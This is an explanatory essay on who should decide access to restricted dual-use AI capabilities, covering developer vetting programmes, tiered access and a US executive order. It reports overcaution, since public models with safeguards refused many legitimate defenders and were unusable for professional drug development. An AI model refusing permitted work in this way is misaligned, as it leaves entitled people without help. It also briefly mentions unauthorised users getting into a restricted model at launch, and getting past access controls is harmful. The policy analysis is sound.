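# Who should decide who may use dangerous AI capabilities: developers, governments or credentialing bodies

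## What vetting for dangerous AI capabilities involves

Vetting means checking who an applicant is and what they intend before giving them access to a restricted capability of an AI model. These capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can be used to protect or to harm. The usual example is finding exploitable flaws in software, which defenders need to do to repair them and attackers need to do to break in. In 2026 two American developers, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), both ran programmes that gave only approved users access to such capabilities. Governments, professional bodies and universities already do some of this vetting, and the dispute is over how much more of it they should do.

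### Why a developer approves users instead of releasing or withholding

Developers add safeguards to their public models, using trained refusals and filters that block risky requests or pass them to a weaker model. A developer can therefore sell one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both current in late 2026, share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can buy Fable, whose safeguards limit it in cybersecurity and biology, but only vetted users can get Mythos. The safeguards make little difference to most customers. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The safeguards mainly affect specialists who work in the blocked areas every day.

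In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected cybersecurity defenders access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, under the initiative described in its *Claude Project Glasswing*. The model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about. Full release would have given attackers the same ability before anyone had made repairs, while withholding the model from everyone would have left the flaws for somebody else to discover. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reported that Anthropic restricted the model because the software industry needed time to prepare, and he found the restriction justified. A restriction meant to give people time to prepare loses its value as other models gain the same abilities, especially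 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without permission.

In biology, a model that understands how molecules bind to targets in the body can speed up the search for medicines, but some of the same knowledge could help someone cause disease. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, reports that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed to bind to 12 targets did so in outside laboratories, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15%. Yet in August Anthropic was still diverting public users' questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, and conceded that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional drug development. OpenAI had also acknowledged, in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims, and had offered selected institutions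 a less restricted service.

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, argued that incautious access raises the risk of misuse, while excessive caution can centralise power and stifle research. They also pointed out that there was little evidence for choosing between the two. Vetting is meant to avoid this choice by sorting users, so its success depends on how accurately it sorts them.

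### From GPT-2 to the restricted models of 2026

The practice goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text-generating model, GPT-2, and declined to publish the full version. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use the model to generate deceptive or abusive text at scale. It released a much smaller version instead, which MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full size. In May OpenAI adopted two mechanisms. Under staged release, it published larger versions over time, so that people could study the effects of one before the next appeared. Under partnership-based sharing, it gave the largest versions early to chosen partners in AI and security research. Partnership-based sharing is closer to vetting because it makes access depend on who the user is, whereas staged release gives everyone access to each version at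 the same time.

By 2026, developers were routinely selecting who could use some of their models. OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, in April for qualified corporate customers in the United States. It extended access to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), and ran a separate trusted-access scheme for cybersecurity. Anthropic followed the Preview with Mythos 5 in June, and said safeguards were "lifted in some areas" for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, sees continuity with 2019 but complains that developers still set their terms ad hoc and have no shared standard.

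### The steps of vetting

Vetting has seven steps: choosing the capability to restrict, writing the eligibility criteria, verifying identity, judging the application, monitoring use, withdrawing access and hearing appeals. Faith Chebet, a hypothetical applicant used here to illustrate these steps, is a vulnerability researcher in Kenya with no employer. She has reported flaws to software makers for years, and they have publicly credited her for them.

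Chebet's position depends first on which restrictions apply to the capability. Kembery and colleagues divide that decision into which parts of a model to share, what people may do with those parts, and which groups may do it. Anthropic's cyber programme loosens only the safeguards and doesn't change the model itself. Restrictions can also change over time. In September 2026 Anthropic began to let every Fable 5.1 user search for vulnerabilities, so Chebet could do this without applying to anyone. Anthropic still diverted requests to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) or to run penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system). Governments can set restrictions too. US Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, relies on a classified threshold that the government sets.

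Many programmes grade their eligibility criteria into access tiers, each of which unlocks certain abilities for users who meet certain conditions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Access tier | Work it opens | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
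| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, building exploits and offensive tools | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Two weeks, longer under current demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations only, up to 25 users | None |

No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data.

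Anthropic wrote these criteria, but other bodies decide who can satisfy them. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can show, for instance, an accreditation from CREST, an industry body for security testers, or full membership of an international forum of incident-response teams. Such an accreditation is a credential, meaning a statement by an outside body that a person or organisation has passed its checks. The firm can also point to a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Chebet might well have several such credits, but they would not help her, because the credit must be in a firm's name and she is an individual. The organisations-only rule excludes her before anyone reviews her application, so whoever wrote the criteria has more power over her than the person who judges applications. A biologist in her position would fare even worse, because OpenAI's *Request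 Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires both an organisational affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission.

Identity verification means proving that an applicant is the person or organisation they claim to be. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks businesses for their legal name, address and registration number. The news site Blockport reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* that Anthropic has outsourced its users' identity checks to a firm called Persona. In Chebet's case, the Kenyan state would issue the document, a contractor could compare her face with it, and Anthropic would accept the result. The check would not reveal her intentions, since a criminal can also hold a valid passport.

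Whoever judges the application also considers the applicant's intentions. The decider is the body with the final say, and it can make a false refusal, which turns away an honest applicant, or a false admission, which lets in a dangerous one. Anthropic is the decider for the two lower tiers of its cyber programme. For Specialized Access, it reviews every application "in collaboration with the US government", but it doesn't say publicly which of them prevails if they disagree. A decider can also approve an organisation and let someone else choose the individual users. OpenAI approves an organisation for GPT-Rosalind, and the organisation's administrators then choose who may use it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. In a laboratory at an American university without a company-wide agreement, the lead scientist applies and controls access for the group. An institution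 that vouches for its members and answers for them in this way is a trust anchor, which Chebet doesn't have.

After approval, somebody has to monitor what users do. By default, Anthropic keeps the data that passes through its Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. It also plans a system in which large customers would store that data themselves and, by default, carry out any human review of it, so they would do part of the monitoring of their own use. Similarly, OpenAI's biology terms already require the customer to name a person to oversee use of the programme and to report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. A lone researcher like Chebet has no colleague to oversee their use, so the developer would have to do it or accept that nobody does.

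Developers and governments can both withdraw access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or end access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that violates its policies, and OpenAI has similar discretion under its biology terms. In June 2026, according to RUSI, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, and the company cut off every customer to ensure it complied. Chebet would have lost access to the public model too, whatever her record.

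Appeals are the least developed part of the process. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. OpenAI tells applicants with questions about a GPT-Rosalind decision to follow the instructions in the decision notice, or to contact support if those are unclear. An appeal normally goes to someone other than the original decision-maker, but neither company's instructions name such a person. A professional body, an ombudsman or a court could hear appeals even if the developer made every earlier decision.

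### Private gatekeeping and delegated vetting

A different body can take each step, so the question of who should decide can have a different answer for each one. Someone might want a government to choose which capabilities to restrict, because it has intelligence about threats, but want security professionals to judge whether a particular tester is competent and honest. Someone else might trust a developer to monitor its own systems but not to hear complaints against itself.

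The main distinction is between private gatekeeping and delegated vetting. In private gatekeeping, the model's developer decides who gets access. A contractor may check passports and an industry body may accredit testers, as long as the developer weighs their findings and makes the final decision. Anthropic's Red Team Access is an example, since the company warns applicants that meeting the listed conditions does not guarantee approval. In delegated vetting, a government, professional body, research institution or credentialing service decides eligibility, or supplies a finding that the developer accepts. The developer may still run the model, monitor its use and cut off anyone who abuses it.

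Actual programmes mix the two. With GPT-Rosalind, a private company decides which organisations get access, and those organisations choose the individual users. With Specialized Access, a government takes part in the judgement, but the terms of that collaboration are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government advises or decides.

Under the present rules, Chebet can apply for Defense Access with an identity document and an account of her work. That tier would let her confirm flaws, and it covers bug bounty research, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. She would need an organisation behind her to get the higher tier, which allows exploit development. A credentialing body that examined individuals could vouch for her skill and record even if she had no organisation, but she could get the higher tier only if the developer agreed to accept the body's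 judgement and dropped the rule against individual applicants.

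## The case for developers choosing their own users

The case for private gatekeeping is that developers are well placed to do it. A developer usually learns what its model can do before anyone else, sees how customers use it, can cut off an abuser within minutes and takes the blame if a customer causes harm. Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on these advantages, though in the spring of 2026 they chose their users in very different ways.

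### What the developer knows and controls

A developer's knowledge of its model matters most when the model turns out to have an ability that nobody planned. Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview to attack software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) traces the ability to general improvements in the model's reasoning about code and its capacity to work alone. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reported that the model turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks. Anthropic's first partners were working with the model in March 2026, weeks before the public announcement. An outside decision-maker would first have had to learn that the ability existed, write criteria and find people to apply them. Anthropic did brief US agencies before the launch, but *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* (Platformer) reported that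 it was unclear whether the government would accept the company's offer of help in evaluating the model.

Outsiders can catch up with a developer's knowledge of its model once they have access. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. The model also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, though the network had no active defenders. The developer therefore has a head start in understanding the model, but Anthropic knows no more than anyone else about a stranger who applies to use it.

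A developer can monitor strangers after giving them access. When OpenAI launched its cyber scheme in February, it pointed out in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that the wording of a request to find vulnerabilities often does not reveal whether the user means well. A developer can also consider the user's later requests, which a body that examines applicants once and issues a certificate cannot do.

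Developers see only part of what their users do, however. In April OpenAI warned that it might limit access to its more permissive models for customers whose data it does not retain, and said it sees less when people use its models through another company's platform. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. No developer can see what a user does with a flaw after the session ends.

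Developers can withdraw access quickly. OpenAI says changes to a project's access settings in Daybreak, the current name of its cyber programme, take effect within about 15 minutes. After finding a technical fault in its identity verification, the company removed access from the affected individual accounts, apologised and invited their owners to reapply, without promising to readmit them. It needed nobody's permission to do this, which supports the case for private gatekeeping, although the fault was in its own checks. Developers can act quickly because they run the servers, and they would still run them if somebody else made the decisions. The US Commerce Secretary relied on Anthropic's control over access in June, when he ordered the company to suspend foreign users.

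The claim about blame needs more qualification. Under the application form for OpenAI's biology programme, customers must cover the company's liabilities to third parties if anyone uses their approved credentials in breach of the terms, although government bodies that cannot lawfully agree to this are exempt. OpenAI has shifted part of the legal cost of misuse onto the customers it vets. Damage to reputation is harder to shift, because a break-in embarrasses the developer regardless of its contracts. For example, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* that a small group of unauthorised users in a private online forum got into Mythos on launch day.

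Developers are also more likely to be blamed for serving a criminal than for turning away a defender. Investigators may trace an attack to the model a criminal used, but they will rarely trace a breach to a developer's refusal to serve the defender. A developer that worried only about blame would therefore restrict access too much, and its models might refuse too many requests. Many defenders were meeting high refusal rates from the leading models by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The desire for customers pushes developers to restrict less, so their caution depends partly on which pressure is stronger at the time.

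### Selection by hand: Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven other named partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the partners' systems make up a very large part of what attackers can target worldwide. For example, if Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, it protects everyone who installs the fix.

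Anthropic chose partners more for the importance of their code than for their trustworthiness, so it avoided most of the difficulty of vetting. It did not need to verify the identities of companies as well known as Cisco and Apple. The partners were to use the model for defensive work on their own software and on open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which it expected to cover substantial use during the preview, and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. After the preview, participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. A token is a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Tech Jacks Solutions, a small consultancy, observed that at this price Anthropic was rationing access by ability to pay as well as by selection.

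Anthropic gave reasons for its choices, but Tech Jacks Solutions noted at the time that it had published no membership criteria. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate scheme, but a hospital or a regional bank could not tell what it would need to qualify. Anthropic also barred partners from sharing their findings until May, as Security Boulevard reported in *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (2026).

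On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) it gave a more definite reason for the selection, saying that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic and estimating that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group brought in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first group had covered poorly. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. Anthropic said it had worked closely with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government before expanding, but it announced the expansion as its own decision.

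The early results were good for the firms Anthropic chose. Mosk compared them with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude, and found that the chosen firms more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed. They took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the chosen firms' flaws within a month of disclosure, and this share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. Mosk also compared the chosen firms with large firms outside China and found no change in the number of exploited flaws. These results suggest that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but they don't show that there were fewer attacks.

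Developers also have a good argument for giving access first to the owners of code. In its May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that security work was now limited by how fast people could check and repair flaws, not by how fast flaws could be found. It had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had so far patched 75, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Companies that fixed their own code moved faster. When repairs are the bottleneck, giving a model to someone who can fix flaws does more good than giving it to someone who can only report them.

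None of this shows that Anthropic should have been the one to choose, since a government that gave the model to the same firms could have expected similar results. Mosk's comparison also cannot show whether a different list of firms would have done better, because Anthropic did not pick the firms at random and the Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules.

The choice put independent researchers who earn bug bounties at a disadvantage, because they had only public models. Mosk found that researchers who had previously worked only on the chosen firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They stayed in the market. Someone like Faith Chebet, the unaffiliated Kenyan researcher, could have carried on by searching software that Mythos had not yet reached.

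Developers cannot select many more users by hand. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but by then it had chosen about 200. In October it moved the Glasswing members into the top tier of its Cyber Verification Program, which organisations apply to join.

### Selection by rule: from Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

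OpenAI began by letting users apply for access. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, which it piloted in February 2026, individuals who proved their identity online got fewer refusals on security work. A separate track, open only by invitation, offered more capable or permissive models. On 14 April, a week after Glasswing, OpenAI announced it would expand the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less often, for customers in the highest tiers.

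OpenAI launched Daybreak in May and split it into two tiers on 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). OpenAI reported in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using it by September. That is about ten times as many organisations as Glasswing had in June, but the comparison overstates OpenAI's lead because its total covers both tiers, and the lower tier lets users do much less.

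OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test that compares how often a model completes advanced requests at different levels, such as building a chain of exploits or getting around a login. The test used GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, at the first two levels and the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber at the third.

| Level | Who may have it | What changes | Advanced requests completed |
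|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Nothing | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on defensive work | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Specialised cyber models, fewer refusals on penetration testing and exploit work | 95.0% |

Blue still helps with everyday defence. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference between levels with a flaw that was already public. The ordinary model refused to write a working exploit for it. The version for verified defenders wrote one for checking their repairs, but refused to run it against a live target. The specialised model built a tool for attacking live targets and tested it on a local service. A defender checking a repair may need only the intermediate version, but a professional penetration tester needs the specialised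 one.

An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and register a physical security key. Persona, a contractor that Anthropic also uses, then checks a government identity document. Biometric Update reported in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* that OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI announced the key requirement for 1 September and gave existing users until 1 October to comply. The key holds a secret that its owner cannot copy to another device, so a thief who steals a password still cannot get into the account.

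The key protects a user's account from thieves, but it doesn't prevent misuse by a dishonest user who buys one. Identity checks have the same limit. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and it also relies on other safeguards.

Chebet could apply for Blue if OpenAI offers it in Kenya, since Daybreak is not available in every region. She could not apply for Red, which is closed to individuals apart from a few exceptions that nobody can apply for. Blue also offers less on OpenAI's best models than it once did. As of November, OpenAI applied its standard safeguards to Blue users of Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and reduced refusals on these newer models only for Red customers. It said it was working to extend the reduction on Astra to Blue. Red customers need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised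 model.

### Whether writing the rules is a central decision

OpenAI presented its scheme as a way to avoid choosing people. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised to use clear, objective criteria and to automate the checks over time. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

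Rules have advantages over selection by hand. An applicant who can read the conditions can try to meet them, and a reviewer who must apply them has less room for favouritism. A small water company unknown to Anthropic could not have put itself forward for Glasswing in April by meeting a published test. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on AI and the economics of finding software flaws, adds, in favour of trust-based access, that a programme with more varied users creates more chances for different organisations to report results that others can reproduce.

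But whoever writes the conditions decides which kinds of people can meet them. OpenAI chose to require a paid plan, exclude some regions and keep individuals out of Red, and each of these choices settles thousands of cases before anyone applies. With automation, no official has to judge each applicant, but one company still sets the conditions for everyone. OpenAI can avoid having to "centrally decide" if that means handpicking applicants, but not if it means that a single organisation determines who qualifies, since OpenAI does that every time it revises its rules.

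OpenAI also handpicks users for the abilities that matter most. It reviews requests before enabling access, warns that approval is not automatic and weighs, among other things, an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which is a judgement on which reasonable reviewers could disagree. On the day of the April announcement, Willison (2026) noted that users still had to apply separately for the best tools, which did not feel "particularly different" to him from Glasswing. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had signed up. Most were large banks or security and technology companies, and five were also launch partners in Glasswing.

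The US government also had to wait for access. In April OpenAI was not offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to US agencies for their own use, and told reporters that it would evaluate their access through its internal governance and safety reviews. It did give the model to American and British government testers to assess. A company that decides whether a government may use a defensive tool is making a central decision.

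OpenAI's principle is therefore a reason to prefer rules to discretion, whoever applies them. It doesn't favor developers, because a government or a professional body could also publish objective criteria and automate the checks. The better argument for developers is the practical one that they know the model and run the service. That argument justifies some discretion, and OpenAI would do better to admit that it uses discretion and defend it.

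### The same method in biology

OpenAI chooses users for GPT-Rosalind in much the same way. OpenAI's *Request access* requires an organisation to show that it does legitimate research "with clear public benefit", has controls against misuse and limits access to people who need it. Its representative also goes through a government ID check. OpenAI then decides which of two tiers the organisation qualifies for. Discovery, which is monitored more strictly, covers everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments, and Research covers frontier biology. A separate biology access tier lets vetted organisations use OpenAI's general models for legitimate life sciences work.

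With Rosalind Biodefense, OpenAI moved closer to choosing users by hand. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes how the company pays for access and gives technical support to developers building defences such as early outbreak detection. One of the first was Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which helps laboratories spot dangerous orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI also gave access to selected US government and allied partners, and to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works on vaccines.

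In these programmes OpenAI judges which research benefits the public. Its knowledge of GPT-Rosalind helps it assess what a user could do with the model, but doesn't make it particularly good at comparing the public benefit of a vaccine project with that of a disease surveillance project, which research funders do routinely.

### The developer's conflict of interest

The main objection to private gatekeeping is that the developer profits from its own decisions. The customers it admits may pay for use, and some applicants are its competitors. Tech Jacks Solutions pointed out that Glasswing brought Anthropic revenue, data on how about 50 sophisticated organisations defended themselves, and a reputation for taking safety seriously. These rewards do not show that the restriction was dishonest, but outsiders cannot infer good faith from the restriction alone, because Anthropic had other reasons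 to want it.

Early critics said Anthropic was seeking publicity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused the company of "fear-based marketing" and suggested that the hype around Mythos served to keep advanced AI in the hands of a select group, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman runs a competing company, and by August The Stack was describing OpenAI's own Red customers as an "inner circle". Schneier called the Mythos launch "very much a PR play", The Next Web reported, but he also thought that the people panicking about its implications were right. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who works at another security firm, told Platformer that Glasswing was "really necessary" because he expected open-weight models to match the leading ones at finding bugs within about six months.

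Competition raises a harder problem than publicity. Anthropic's Claude Security and OpenAI's Codex Security both find flaws in customers' code and suggest repairs. A start-up selling a similar service might need Mythos or GPT-5.6-Cyber to keep up, and would have to ask a rival for access. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to use their access in products for outside clients. Security companies that want to do so must join a separate partner programme, which OpenAI expanded in August (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). OpenAI therefore has a say in which security companies can sell services built on its cyber models while it develops its own security product.

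Neither developer has shut out all its rivals. Anthropic admitted Google, which makes competing models, and both developers admitted CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose business is security. But these companies are also valuable partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the first to receive Mythos Preview, and all three offered it to participants through their cloud services. A small competitor has less to offer in return, and if OpenAI refused one for commercial reasons, it would be hard to tell. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it.

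In reply, developers can point to their rules and their spending. OpenAI states that neither a purchase nor a contract guarantees access to Daybreak. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, giving priority to organisations with little money for security, such as water utilities, community banks and local governments. Anthropic offered credits and donations, and it also gave up potential revenue from other customers by keeping Mythos Preview off general sale.

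The spending is good evidence that the companies want more than immediate revenue. It is weaker evidence that they are impartial, since much of it is access to their own products, and a water utility that builds its defences around Daybreak may well become a paying customer when the subsidy ends. OpenAI's rule about purchases also only partly answers the objection, because an individual still needs a paid plan to get a place, even though paying does not guarantee one.

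Neither reply gives outsiders a way to check the decisions. Anthropic came closest in April, when it suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might be the best home for large security projects like Glasswing in the medium term. It did not say whether that body would also choose who gets the model.

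## The case for governments deciding

A government does not sell the model to the applicants it judges, so it avoids the main conflict of interest in private gatekeeping. Voters can also remove the politicians responsible for its decisions. Unlike a developer, a government can draw on intelligence about threats, prosecute offenders and impose the same rule on every developer in its territory. In June 2026 the United States began to use some of these powers over new AI models, but without a law defining who qualified for access. An older American programme for dangerous pathogens has such a law, and it shows what fuller government vetting would involve.

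### What a government can do that a developer cannot

A developer can confirm from registration papers that a company exists, but it is unlikely to learn that a foreign intelligence service controls the company. A security agency may already know. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that, after Mythos was released, US officials worried that some of the partners Anthropic had admitted under its own procedures had close links to China. The concern reportedly involved a South Korean telecommunications provider. Officials did not publish their evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic had admitted a partner it should have refused or the officials' concerns would have excluded a legitimate one.

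Intelligence helps most with people and firms that agencies already watch. Agencies probably have no file on Faith Chebet, the independent Kenyan researcher, and that is only weak evidence that she is honest. If officials can't explain a refusal without exposing a source, the developer has to take their word for it.

Prosecution deters people who would not mind losing an account. Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. But prosecutors can bring these cases no matter who approved the user, so this power doesn't by itself require the government to choose users. Government vetting does add one deterrent, because knowingly lying to a federal agency about something that matters to its decision is a crime in the United States. A dishonest applicant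 would therefore risk prison before doing any damage. The threat of prosecution is less effective against attackers in countries that will not extradite them.

A stronger reason for governments to decide is that they can bind every developer at once. When developers decide separately, an applicant refused by one can try the next. If each of three developers has a 10% chance of wrongly admitting a particular criminal, and their errors are independent, the criminal has a 27% chance of getting in somewhere, compared with 10% if one decision binds all three. In practice the difference would be smaller, because developers check similar documents and even use the same contractor, so their errors would overlap.

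By the same arithmetic, a government whose decision binds all developers is more likely to shut out honest applicants. If three developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing Chebet, all three would refuse her one time in a thousand, but a government with the same error rate would shut her out one time in ten. The government therefore needs a better way to correct wrongful refusals than a developer does.

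A government can also bind only the developers it can reach. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable and GPT-5.6, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The US government has no power to make Moonshot deny anyone access. Even at home its legal tools are limited. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that the Commerce Department could publish a single export control with technical parameters to show all developers which models concern it. But export law mainly governs access by foreigners and would not settle which Americans may use a model. The department had also long advised companies that using cloud software remotely was not an export, according to Mayer Brown.

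Accountability to voters matters because much of the harm from a mistake falls on the public. If attackers shut down a hospital, its patients suffer whether or not the hospital was the developer's customer. A government can give weight to those patients when it decides who should get defensive tools first. The executive order does this by directing the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, to make access easier for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

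Politicians have interests of their own, though. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives its own party's national committee early access before an election and denies it to the other party. A financial conflict could also return if the government owned part of the leading AI companies, an idea President Trump has floated, according to an Associated Press story carried by Broadband Breakfast as *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026). A government with shares in OpenAI would profit from some of the customers it approved.

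### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, after weeks of delay caused by arguments inside the administration about how strict and how mandatory it should be. Section 3, on access to models, sets out a process that starts with testing the model and ends with choosing its users (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

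Officials first have to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and then choose a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to do this, in consultation with other offices. Secrecy is useful because a published test could show adversaries which abilities American agencies fear most. The process covers only cyber capabilities, so a model dangerous only in biology would fall outside it.

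The Director of the NSA decides whether a model crosses the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and others. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, calls this choice significant because the NSA is an intelligence agency, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which also tests AI, is a civilian one. The criteria are classified, so developers may not know in advance whether their models will qualify, and the criteria don't go through the public comment that federal standards normally do.

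Developers can then join a voluntary framework, under which they may ask the government whether an unfinished model is covered. If it is, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The order counts the 30 days back from that release to selected outsiders, although press reports often described them as 30 days before public release, which might come considerably later. The access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property, which the order leaves to the framework.

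Developers may then "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access, to promote secure innovation and strengthen critical infrastructure. This is the order's only provision on who should receive a restricted model first. It lists no qualifications for trusted partners and provides no application process or rule for who prevails when the developer and the government disagree. Ropes & Gray warned that the selection could create a tiered market in which some companies get the best models early.

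Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Just Security, a law and policy publication, argued that the President could lawfully create such a requirement only under a statute, whether existing or newly passed by Congress, and that the order does not rely on an existing one. The disclaimer applies only to that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department could therefore still use export controls, and ten days later it did so to block foreign access to Anthropic's newest models.

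The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so neither Chebet nor an American hospital could use it to demand a decision.

The order's framework is voluntary, so it lacks the main advantage of government vetting, the ability to bind every developer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow or if the review was too short to find the risks. It added that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

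### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had its next model, GPT-5.6, ready in late June, more than a month before the framework was due. It had been showing the model to officials for about a month. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to limit the launch to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

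Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and warned the company not to go ahead until more agencies had signed off, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. In a memo obtained by The Information, Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview.

OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June with about 20 companies. OpenAI had known it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company said it shared names and officials gave feedback, Roytburg and Nolan reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). OpenAI did not publish the names, so outsiders cannot tell whether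 officials investigated each company or only looked over a list of well-known ones, or whether they refused any.

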